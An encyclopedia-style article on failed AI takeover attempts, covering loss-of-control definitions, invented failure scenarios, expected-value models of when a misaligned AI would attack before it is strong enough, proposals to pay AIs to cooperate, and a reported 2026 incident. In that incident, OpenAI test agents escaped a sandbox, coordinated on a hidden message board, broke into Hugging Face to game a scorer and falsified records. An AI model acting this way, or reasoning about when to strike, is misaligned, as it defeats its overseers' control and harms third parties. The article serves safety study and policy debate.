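# The aftermath of a failed AI takeover attempt

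## What a failed AI takeover attempt is

A failed AI takeover attempt is a deliberate but unsuccessful attempt by an artificial intelligence (AI) system to gain control that people could not take back. People remain in charge afterward, but the damage may range from none to many deaths and wrecked infrastructure in several countries. As far as anyone knows, no AI has made such an attempt. AI safety researchers study the possibility because an AI could act before it had the means to succeed. Governments, companies and the public would then have to repair any damage and decide what to do with the technology behind the attempt.

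The systems at issue are mostly AI agents. These are programs, built on large language models, that carry out long tasks by writing code, using the internet and directing other programs.

### Misaligned AI and takeover attempts

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Training can produce one by accident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes two ways this happens. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for their actual goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right without making the answers more accurate. Second, the system may learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same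 place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Neither experiment involved a bid for power. The argument for worrying about takeover is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a capable system with a goal people would reject has a reason to conceal what it is doing, resist shutdown and gather the means to prevent correction. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) treats "takeover avoidance" as one of several rival meanings of "alignment", so a model can be misaligned by one researcher's standard but not by another's.

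A takeover attempt is a deliberate effort by an AI to gain control that people could not take back. "Deliberate" here means that the system's actions fit together as steps toward control, as a chess program's moves fit together as steps toward checkmate, whether or not the system is conscious. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), reserves "AI takeover" for the full disempowerment of humanity, and points out that a power-seeking AI may aim at much less, such as escaping onto the internet to have more freedom and resources. Such an escape is alarming, but it is part of a takeover attempt only if it is a step toward control.

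In most takeover scenarios, the AI waits until it is likely to succeed. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, gives a hypothetical example. A company relies more and more on an AI research assistant, which tries to take over only when it has enough resources and influence to be confident of overpowering humanity. A premature attempt is one an AI makes while its chance of success is still low, perhaps because its developers are about to replace it.

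### Loss of control, and what "failed" means

Loss of control is a broader term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used "no clear path to regaining control" instead, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that older wording. The newer wording suits failed attempts better, because a government facing a rogue AI might see a clear path back to control that would cause serious harm, such as cutting the power to every large data centre in the country.

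Other definitions are broader and count control as lost even where regaining it would be easy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, uses a similar test in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced its first brief.

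There is an aftermath to plan for only if recovery is possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases a scheme for emergency planning on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. If recovery is extremely costly, responders have to contain the AI (cut it off from the computers, networks and power it needs), neutralize it (make sure that no working copy can start again) and then restore services and institutions. If recovery is impossible, all useful effort has to come beforehand. Gruetzemacher's impossible cases include both extinction and futures in which people survive but remain marginalized indefinitely.

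Whether a takeover attempt can be stopped also depends on the infrastructure as well as the AI. A system that could be stopped in a country where staff can shut down power stations by hand might be unstoppable in one where the stations accept any command that arrives over a network. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that engineers can act in advance to move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

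An AI takeover attempt fails if people never lose control, or if they lose control and then regain it, perhaps after enormous harm. In a successful takeover, by definition, people cannot regain control.

"Failed" therefore describes who holds control at the end, not how many people were hurt. Similarly, a coup that kills hundreds but leaves the government in office has failed. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separate these questions by placing scenarios on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three grades. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as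 in human extinction. A failed attempt could fall under either of the milder grades, and the bounded grade covers a very wide range of outcomes.

People who are "still in control" after a failed attempt may also have less control than the phrase suggests. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. By that definition, a government that has defeated an AI but cannot get food or electricity to its cities has lost much of its control. The attempt has still failed, because what remains of human authority answers to people.

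### Four ways an attempt can fail

The examples that follow are invented, and a real case could combine several of them.

People may catch the AI before it acts. Suppose an agent that maintains software for a cloud company has spent months hiding stolen passwords in old code, along with instructions for later copies of itself, for use once the company puts it in charge of a much larger data centre. An engineer looking into an odd storage bill finds the files, and the company shuts the agent down. Nobody is hurt, but the only evidence is those files. People will argue over whether they amount to a plan, and the company may well prefer to call the incident a bug.

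People may stop the AI while it is acting. Suppose an AI that runs a telephone company's network copies itself to rented servers in three countries and starts locking out the human administrators. Engineers notice within hours. Over the next two days, the company and three governments disconnect the servers. They also disconnect many other systems, because nobody is sure where all the copies are. Emergency calls fail in several cities, and some callers die. Much of the harm in this case comes from the countermeasures, though they may still have been the right decision.

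An AI may do serious damage and still be unable to hold power. For example, it might seize the control systems of a region's electricity grid and demand that the government hand over its data centres. Thousands of people could die in the blackout. But if the AI needed human workers to guard buildings, deliver fuel and replace broken parts, soldiers could walk into the data centres after three weeks and switch off the machines. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need to function at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. An AI that held only one or two of these might be able to wreck a country without being anywhere near able to run it.

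A takeover attempt also counts as failed if the AI conquers only part of the world. *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a scenario in which an AI about as smart as a very smart politician escapes and tries to take over the world. It takes over only North Korea before it is stopped.

An attempt may also fail through the AI's own errors. For example, an AI could cut a city's electricity to slow down the people searching for it, and the outage could destroy its only working copy. A contributor to the same LessWrong discussion connects such mistakes to a known theoretical problem, in which an agent does not model itself as part of the physical world. Such an agent might disable the machine it runs on or fail to make backups. This is the least reassuring kind of failure, because no human safeguard worked and a later system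 might not make the same mistake.

### Malfunction, misuse and reversed takeovers

An AI malfunction can be as destructive as a takeover attempt without the AI attempting anything. Stix and colleagues separate misalignment from what they call "pure malfunctions", and Gruetzemacher makes a related distinction between adversarial and accidental loss of control. In one of his accidental cases, a group of AI systems compete for resources so quickly that they drain an energy supply before people can step in. The competition ends once engineers disconnect the systems from each other. An adversarial AI would look for a way around the disconnection, and responders could not assume they were safe because they saw no further activity.

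News coverage blurs this line by using "rogue" more loosely. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) explains that an AI agent goes rogue when it takes action beyond the task it was asked to perform. Agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did so in July 2026 when they broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. According to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), they did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The breach was serious, but cheating on a test falls far short of seizing control that people could not take back.

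In human misuse, the goal belongs to a person. Veiga recounts a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, in which hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies. Investigators of such an attack look for people with ordinary motives, and the remedy may be to arrest them or cut off their access. Misuse and takeover attempts can overlap, since someone might instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that people should have less of it. A reasonable test is whether that person could still stop the AI. If not, and the AI goes on to seek control for itself, the aftermath would look much like that of an attempt the AI had begun on its own.

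A takeover that people later reverse is harder to classify. Suppose an AI governs the world for ten years, with no human institution able to challenge it, until a flaw in its hardware lets people overthrow it. The takeover proved reversible, but it would still be odd to call those ten years a failed attempt, and the survivors would have to rebuild institutions from nothing. In a failed attempt, governments or other human institutions remain able to act against the AI throughout. Chin and colleagues also stress that control is always relative to someone, so the classification depends on whose control is in question. In the North Korean example, North Koreans have lived through a takeover even though the attempt failed for the world as a whole.

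### The aftermath and the evidence about it

A failed AI takeover attempt raises three questions. The first is how much damage it did, including harm from the measures that stopped it. The second is what recovery would take, which involves restoring services and deciding whether people can trust the AI systems still running. The third is whether governments, companies and voters would accept lasting limits on AI, or whether rivals would soon resume racing to develop it.

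People who are hopeful about the political response often rely on the idea of a warning shot, a harmful or alarming event that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. In his earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith argues that, other things being equal, such events are better early than late because researchers and policymakers need time to absorb the evidence. He adds that more attention may not be enough if the underlying problem is hard.

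Some people define the term by its effect instead. The opening post of *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* requires the event to change the minds of more than half of the relevant sceptics. One commenter objects that COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about pandemics that threaten human survival. The objection is a good one because it is uncertain whether people will respond to a warning, and a definition should leave that question open.

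People can also disagree about whether an event reveals a larger danger. After the Hugging Face breach, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, quoted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, who called for treating it as a warning shot. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, replied that the panel had presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. A failed takeover attempt with few casualties could easily start the same argument.

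Experts disagree about whether loss of control is realistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before the Hugging Face breach, calls the scenarios "hypothesised". It reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

There is no known AI takeover attempt, so all the evidence about the aftermath is indirect. The agent incidents of 2026 show how real AI systems behave when they escape their restrictions, but not what they would do if they were seeking control. Cyberattacks on power grids and companies give some idea of how long repairs take when the attackers are human. Reactor accidents, a pandemic and the grounding of an aircraft type show how regulators and the public treat a technology they have come to distrust, but in those cases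 the source of the danger was not working against the people trying to contain it.

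## Why an AI might act before it is strong enough

A misaligned AI that reasons well would seem to have no reason to attempt a takeover it will probably lose. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the best-known version of this argument. In Bostrom's scenario, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, but each smarter generation of systems makes fewer such mistakes, so engineers conclude that smarter AI is safer. They then test a far more capable system in a sandbox (a closed test environment). Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, and they release it. Bostrom calls what happens next the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes without warning once it is strong enough to win.

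A misaligned AI can behave well until it is strong enough to take over only if waiting doesn't ruin its chances and it can tell when it has waited long enough. If every misaligned AI did this, no takeover attempt would fail, and people would see good behaviour until the moment they lost.

### Whether the AI can afford to wait

An AI might act early because developers keep retraining their models and replacing them with newer ones. Retraining may change the AI's goal, and replacement may end its chance of pursuing that goal. In a comment thread under *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one participant writes that a model which regards replacement as death is "on death row by default". According to another comment, however, AIs that think strategically will hold back for longer if they are likely to fail or be caught.

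A simple calculation shows when each of them would be right. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI and a failed attempt 0. Call its chance of success today p_now, its chance at some later date p_later, and its chance of surviving unchanged until then s. The AI does better by acting now if

p_now > s × p_later

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but has only a 10% chance of lasting the year with its goals intact. Waiting gives it a 6% chance of success (0.1 × 0.6), so it acts now, even though it will fail nine times in ten. It would wait only if its chance of lasting the year were better than one in six.

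The result changes if the AI places some value on being peacefully replaced, say 0.05, perhaps because the next model will do a little of what it wanted. Waiting is then worth 0.06 + (0.9 × 0.05) = 0.105, which is slightly better than attacking now. But an AI that put its present chance of success at 11% would still attack.

Whether an AI should wait also depends on how fast its chance of success is growing. If it has a 10% chance of being replaced each month, and replacement is worth nothing to it, waiting another month is worthwhile only if its chance of success grows by more than a ninth in that month, for example from 10% to over 11.1%. An AI that is gaining power quickly can therefore have reason to wait even if its developers replace models often. AIs whose prospects have stopped improving have the most reason to gamble.

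An AI may not need to survive for its goals to be achieved. Bostrom points out that it might accept its own termination if it expected the programmers to give the next system a similar goal. It might also malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers would trust its successor more. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a model that cannot escape. Two more generations are due in the next two years, and the second will be able to escape. The current model has reason to cooperate for its successors' sake only if it can influence their goals, or if similar training gives them similar goals.

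In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AIs safely, doubts that an AI could rely on its successor sharing its goals, whether by design or by chance. A "schemer" here is an AI that hides its misalignment in order to gain power later. The AI's developers have already failed to give it the goals they wanted, so it has little reason to think it could do better with its successor, especially in secret. If training produces misaligned goals more or less at random, two misaligned models will seldom share one. Redwood adds that developers could deliberately vary the training data between generations to make shared goals less likely. This would make it harder for successive models to work together, but in the timing model it also lowers s and so gives each of them more reason to act at once.

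Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. A state that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still can, because its rival cannot credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The paper treats AI as the rising power and humanity as the declining one, so people have a motive to strike first, and AIs that expect this have a motive to strike before them. A single model facing replacement is in a different position, because its own chances to act are running out even as AI in general grows stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses the same idea in a model of bargaining between humans and AIs, where the declining party "may prefer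 to act while it still can".

An AI with poor prospects can also choose small acts of sabotage over an open takeover attempt. Redwood defines an early schemer as one with no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Its fictional example, CoCo-Q, finds security holes in its data centre but no plan that seems worth the risk of getting caught. It never attempts a takeover and instead quietly sabotages safety research, and a later model takes over. The example shows a gap in the timing model, because small acts of sabotage carry less risk than an open attempt, and an AI might choose them even when it does not expect to last.

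### Misjudged odds

An AI might also attack too early because it overestimates its chances. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that among many AIs plotting takeover, the first to attack will tend to be the most overconfident. The principle is named after a player in a well-known video of an online game, who charges at the monsters while his teammates are still planning.

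titotal illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 hostile AIs. Each estimates how many years it needs to reach, say, an 80% chance of victory. The right answer is ten, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of the AIs are within two years of the truth. The first attack nevertheless comes most often at around 3.8 years. With only ten AIs it comes at around 7.5 years, which is still too early. With three AIs, the first attack is on time only if none of them underestimates, which under these assumptions happens one time in eight.

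In another version, developers release steadily better AIs over five years. The preparation needed falls from ten years to one, and their estimates of it become more accurate. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker moves 7.6 years too soon. titotal found a case in which the AIs win, but takeover must initially require a century of preparation, so that even the overconfident early models are still plotting when much better ones arrive. With 70 years instead of a century, the first attack was premature again.

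These simulations probably overstate the effect. They treat each AI's error as independent, but a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, and so might different models that share weights, training data or training methods. The number of independent errors may be closer to a handful, one for each model family, than to a thousand. An AI could also allow for its own overconfidence and demand near-certainty before acting. titotal accepts that some would, but sees no reason to expect all of them to. titotal also concedes that the argument could fail if a very rapid jump in capability took an AI from harmless to unbeatable before any weaker one had attempted a takeover.

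An AI's estimate of its chances of winning is likely to be far off. Goldstein points out that humans and AIs have never fought a war, and that scores on AI tests do not translate into odds of victory. He uses this to explain why humans and AIs might disagree about who would win, but it applies just as well to an AI's estimate of its own chances. But uncertainty can also make an AI cautious. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for training AIs to avoid gambles, observes that an AI still in training will probably recognise that an apparent opportunity for takeover might be a test.

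### Rival AIs

An AI that judged its odds perfectly might still have to hurry because of other AIs. titotal argues that if an AI waits too long, a stronger AI with different goals may destroy it. One failed attack could also set off others, since the remaining hostile AIs would expect a security crackdown. In the timing model, both threats lower s.

Rivals can also make a later victory less valuable. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising a few years away. By then, so many AIs with different values may be competing for power that the model gets a small share or nothing. Carlsmith concludes that such a model has less reason to scheme at all. If it could seize some power on its own today, it would also have less reason to wait.

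Hostile AIs could avoid this problem by forming a disciplined group that restrains its more reckless members. titotal thinks this would be difficult, because even a minority of irrational AIs would make it hard for the others to trust anyone, and people might discover the group. The objection is reasonable for AIs from many different developers, but copies of a single model would have much less trouble agreeing.

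### Which failures people would see

Even if some AIs act early, their failures may not look like takeover attempts. According to the opening post in the LessWrong discussion of warning shots, there is only a narrow range of ability between an AI too weak to do frightening damage and one too capable to fail. An AI in that range would probably recognise its position and wait. The post's author gave about a 5% chance to an exception, in which an AI with little to gain from waiting gambles on a 1% chance of success, gets part of the way and fails.

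One commenter asked whether the same narrow range exists for humans, who can kill many people without being able to conquer a country. The commenter expected AI employees to embezzle money, AI assistants to threaten their users and AI soldiers to desert. Such failures make AI less useful, so developers would have strong reasons to fix them, and would gradually remove the visible ones until only the patient, treacherous ones remained. The commenter saw perhaps a 10% to 20% chance that AIs would all want to take over the world, so that a failed takeover would be the only alarming thing people ever saw.

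On this view, AIs would often behave badly but rarely attempt a takeover. By fixing each failure as it appeared, developers could also end up removing the impulsive AIs that would have attacked too early. Failed takeover attempts might have the same effect.

### Stable goals, patience and ambition

The timing model assumes that an AI has one lasting goal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* considers AIs whose apparent goals change with the prompt, the task or the date. If a copy of a model wants something only for the length of one task, its s is close to zero, which favours acting immediately. But its p_now is also tiny, because it cannot prepare for months or count on help from other copies. Such an AI seems more likely to make a clumsy attempt to get money or computing power than to make a serious attempt to take control.

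Impatience has a similar effect. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* describes an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but cannot escape for at least a year. It has no reason to wait until it can escape. It may also have no reason to attempt a takeover today, if it could not finish one and benefit from it within six months.

The AI must also want something that only enormous power can provide. Carlsmith notes that many people could pursue their political goals better as president, yet few run, because running demands a lot and they would probably lose. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept terrible odds for the chance to make 10^70 of them, but one that wants at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, has little reason to attempt a takeover.

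Carlsmith writes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments for AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over very easily. If success is uncertain, the AI's choice also depends on how bad it would consider failure and on what it could get without a takeover. In the worked example, peaceful replacement has to be better than failure by only about 0.044 to make the AI wait. Defences that reduce p_now also give an AI with something to lose a reason to wait.

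A premature takeover attempt therefore seems most likely from an AI that has an ambitious goal, is likely to be replaced soon, and has nothing to gain from cooperating with humans. Not every misaligned AI fits this description, but current development practices could produce AIs that fit much of it. Developers want agents that pursue large objectives, they replace models often, and by default they offer a misaligned model nothing in return for disclosing its goals.

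### Paying an AI to cooperate

Several researchers have proposed changing the last of these conditions. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes the argument for doing so: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one." Redwood Research suggests that a developer could donate money to a foundation that represents an AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety work. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

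The price depends on the AI's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* starts with an AI for which twice the resources are always twice as good. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, only an offer of more than half the universe will satisfy it. The proposal is therefore to train AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In its main example, the value of w dollars is

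u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The value u(w) can approach 1 but never exceed it, however large the payment w becomes. Suppose the AI still sees a 50% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance that people will honour their offer. It prefers the offer if 0.51 × u(w) is greater than 0.50, which requires a payment of only about $394. More generally, some payment will work whenever the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to win by rebelling. An AI tempted to make a premature attempt should often meet that condition, because its chance of winning is low.

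Getting an AI to trust an offer is harder than funding the offer. In the timing example, an offer worth 0.30 would raise the value of waiting to 0.33 if the AI fully believed it. If the AI thought there was only a one-in-five chance that people would keep their word, waiting would be worth 0.114, barely more than attacking. *A taxonomy of barriers* adds that an AI company has no authority to promise away humanity's distant future. It also warns that AI progress could be so fast that little time passes between AIs too weak to need paying and AIs too strong to accept payment. Changeable goals are less of an obstacle, because an AI can take a simple deal as long as the offer makes it behave better.

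Developers would also have to make the training work. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to choose cautiously between low-stakes gambles, then tested whether it stayed cautious when the stakes were astronomically high. Elliott Thornley, who defends the proposal in the LessWrong thread on *Risk-averse AIs*, described results from models about this size as "good but far from perfect". Nobody has shown that such caution would survive in a much more capable AI that was hiding its goals.

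Critics worry that if payment worked, people might lose an early warning. One commenter in the same thread argues that cautious AIs might do nothing, or take deals, until a later AI takes over, whereas an early attempt with very little chance of success could give people clear evidence of the danger. Thornley replies that an AI would probably need more than a 1% chance of winning before it tried, which is a large risk to accept for evidence. The same worry comes up in an exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published the proposal, and the reply there is that people could buy evidence of misalignment from an AI without suffering the damage of an attack. The LessWrong commenter doubts that evidence from a laboratory deal would persuade as many people as a real attempt.

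Paying AIs would mainly prevent the takeover attempts most likely to fail. Thornley calculates that the AI in the main example, whose salary is worth $800 in total, would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was above 99.97%.

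## The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

The nearest real precedent for a failed AI takeover attempt is the July 2026 incident in which about 700 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test, not to take over. But people still had to notice that a large group of AI agents was acting against their wishes, work out where the agents came from and shut them out.

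### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known security flaw. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. In July, OpenAI ran the test mainly on an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent, and also on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The company turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

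Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used the same service to reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

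The agents then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report states that they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to high-level access across several clusters of machines.

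OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken in to steal test solutions. The independent investigators later found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and received full marks.

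### Detection and response

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags the agents' activity; OpenAI lets the test run continue | 0 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised internal service offline | 8 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 10 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 14–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI model | 19 |
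| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network | 22 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face | 23 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | 24 |

OpenAI noticed a problem eight days after the intrusion began and six days after it ended. It told the public two days later. It had also missed earlier chances to prevent the intrusion.

Staff who responded to the alert on 27 June traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. However, the response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board, even though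 another OpenAI team had seen agents using one and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI fixed the software and restarted the tests two days later.

OpenAI's repair erased the old messages, but by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. The repair had not changed the research model, which had done some of its training while the earlier board was in use and had learned to misuse the service.

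OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company still did not know whose agents were responsible, and its disclosure on 16 July, which Willison (2026) quotes, said that the model was "still not known". Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI. On 17 July OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

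Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Nobody connected this to Hugging Face until 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server's address during its investigation. The two companies identified the source of the attack within a day of comparing their findings.

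OpenAI already had monitors that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the estimate may still be too favourable because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident. OpenAI also now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might have stopped the run after an alert like the one on 27 June, if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

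### The independent investigation

OpenAI's first statement left much unexplained. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said the company should share far more so that others could learn from the incident. OpenAI then invited in Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks on their own.

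Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

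These agents formed a group without being told to. They divided up the work, appointed coordinators and agreed on rules for when one agent could veto another's plan. Most recognised that attacking Hugging Face fell outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

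These findings bear on whether misaligned AIs could trust each other enough to attempt a takeover together. Copies of one model cooperated readily, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but would give the group useful information. Other agents recruited them, choosing those that had little computing budget left or that believed they had already spoiled their chances. Agents with little left to lose were easier to persuade to take risks, which broadly fits the timing argument for premature attempts. But only test scores were at stake, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings, so the incident is weaker evidence about how AIs would behave if they were risking their long-term goals.

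The investigators also found that agents had learned to falsify parts of the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small and fairly obvious tests. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The techniques would still have altered the records that human investigators relied on.

The investigators had unusually good access for outsiders. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions. When the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted roughly $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

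They could not run the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that they disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. The agreed period ended on 13 July, so it excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own network. They were not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards or response, to find out how training had produced the behaviour, or to test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

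The amount of material caused some of the limits. Many transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and describing the agents too charitably. They did not notice it lying, but say they might have missed lies. Investigators of a real takeover attempt could face the same problem with much more at stake, because the only tools fast enough to read the evidence might be models related to the one under investigation.

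The researchers also acknowledge that their concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their candour is reassuring, but investigators who need a company's invitation are in a weaker position than those with a legal right to enter.

METR had proposed more thorough investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Under its proposal, AI companies would keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. Investigators could run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain models without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks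 or months. The Hugging Face investigation established a good deal about what the agents did and why they thought it would help them, but its scope excluded the questions about training that METR's proposal is meant to answer.

### How close it came to a takeover

In the week the report came out, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, estimated that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The estimate was widely noticed, but it is her personal view rather than a finding of the investigation, and it is not a probability.

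Cotra compared the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test or look up a forbidden answer. Now more than a thousand agents had worked together for days to undermine the scoring process. She thought another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to secretly run copies of themselves inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled the company and its future models. By then, governments and armies might also depend on those models. She expected AI agents to be capable of running the secret copies within about six months.

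The estimate is a better measure of how quickly the behaviour had worsened than of the remaining distance, because the later steps are of a different kind. The agents at OpenAI made little effort to hide from people and had no plan that extended beyond the test. However, one small event resembles a step in Cotra's scenario. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found security keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service. They benefited from the earlier agents' work without needing to share a long-term goal with them.

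### The Medicare breach

A smaller incident in Australia took longer to come to light than the Hugging Face one. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that it had accessed patient records.

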